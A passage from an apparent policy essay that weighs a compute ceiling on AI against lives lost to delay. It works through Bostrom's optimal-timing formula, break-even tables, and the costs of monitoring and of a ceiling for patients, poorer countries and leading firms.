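Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis supports strong controls on technology, has since argued that a long halt to AI would be a mistake for most people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Everyone alive is going to die without it, on average in about 40 years. If it cured aging, people would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below

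1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting can be better still, because safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀, which is 1/40, and m₁, which is 1/1,400. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

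| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% | Risk today: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the case where the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people wait 9.4 years and launch when the risk is 19 percent. By then another year would cut the risk by only about two percentage points, and about as many people would die waiting.

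The waits are too short because they are based on an annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent. The actual rate is about 0.73 percent, because much of the world is young, and using it lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 20 years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so on Bostrom's own terms the right wait is somewhere between 9.4 and 20 years.

Other changes matter less. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Better medicine without superintelligence would make people willing to wait longer.

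Bostrom also thinks the best time to pause is after the dangerous system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, since researchers can then test the system itself. A low compute ceiling stops developers long before that point, when a year of waiting probably improves safety less.

The paper deliberately leaves out future generations. Carlsmith considers this a "morally glaring omission" when the whole human future is at risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favor of rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

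### A break-even calculation

The trade-off is easier to see with fewer assumptions. About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay costs 30 million lives. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points.

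The required cut grows with the share of deaths that AI would prevent and with the length of the delay:

| Share of deaths prevented | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 points | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 0.37 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 100% | 0.7 points | 3.7 points | 7.3 points |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. The results documented so far don't justify choosing 50 percent of deaths prevented over 5 percent, though AI might one day prevent that many.

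There is also a limit to how long a delay can be worthwhile, because it cannot remove more risk than there is. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent and AI would prevent half of all deaths, even a delay that removed the whole risk would stop being worth it after about 27 years. At a 2 percent risk, the limit is five and a half years. Justifying a ceiling meant to last for decades therefore requires either a high estimate of the danger or a reason to count more than the people now alive.

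Counting future generations lowers the break-even, which is the cut in AI risk needed to justify a year of delay. If ten future people counted for every person alive today, it would fall from 0.37 to about 0.03 percentage points, because the loss from extinction would be 11 times as large while the deaths during the delay would stay the same. But Carlsmith puts the risk of extinction or similar ruin from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove that risk, each year of delay has to cut the danger from AI by at least 0.1 points, however many future people count. He puts the break-even between 0.1 and 1 point a year, and thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

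When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer. This result depends on comparing AI now with AI never. If a ceiling is temporary, later generations would still live longer, and the main loss would fall on people who die before it is lifted.

A ceiling might also be justified if it prevented disasters short of extinction. If it lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people by 3 percentage points, it would save an average of 30 million lives a year, as many as are lost to the delay in the middle row. That reduction is very large, so to justify a ceiling, a society worried only about misuse would need to believe that such a pandemic was quite likely, or that AI would save far fewer lives than the middle row assumes.

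### What monitoring gives up instead

A society that monitors AI use can keep the stronger models and any cures they help produce. But monitoring reduces privacy and free inquiry, and it creates records that an abusive government could later search.

One could try to count these losses in years of life too. Suppose monitoring raises the chance of a lasting dictatorship over a billion people by 1 percentage point, and people value a year under it half as much as a free year. The expected loss is 50 million years of life if the regime lasts a decade, and 500 million if it lasts a century. A year's delay loses 300 million years of life if each of the 30 million people would have lived another ten years. Which loss is larger depends on how long the dictatorship would last, which nobody can estimate.

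Many people would also reject weighing privacy against cures. They think that a government wrongs someone by reading their letters even if nothing bad follows, and that no number of cures makes up for that wrong. Monitoring also leaves more room for consent than a ceiling does. Someone who dislikes monitoring can avoid the service, at least while it is possible to live without AI, but a cancer patient cannot opt out of a ceiling that prevented the discovery of a drug.

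Each policy carries more than one kind of loss. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push the world in a totalitarian direction, and that a short pause could become a permanent ban. Monitoring also has a medical downside, because the safeguards on a model like Fable block some honest biologists.

### Who would bear the costs of a ceiling

Seriously ill patients would lose the most, since they may not survive a five-year delay. By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor a shorter delay.

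In Jones's model, poorer people would accept a higher risk of extinction in return for growth. With a risk aversion of 2, a person with average American consumption would accept up to a 1.7 percent chance of extinction per year in return for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept up to 4 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8 percent. These figures hold only if everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, which is not guaranteed for poorer countries. But a general model that gives good medical advice is worth more where there are few doctors, so under a ceiling poorer countries would lose something that rich countries could replace more easily. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would at least leave them the small open models they can run themselves.

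Companies already ahead would lose future sales and much of the value of their data centers, but they would gain protection from competitors. In the hindsight case, OpenAI and Google would own some of the strongest legal models in the world, and no newcomer could train one as large. The advantage would shrink as methods improved. At a threefold improvement each year, a newcomer could match GPT-4 within the ceiling after

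log(21) / log(3) ≈ 2.8 years.

If the treaty also slowed research, so that methods improved by only 50 percent a year, it would take seven and a half.
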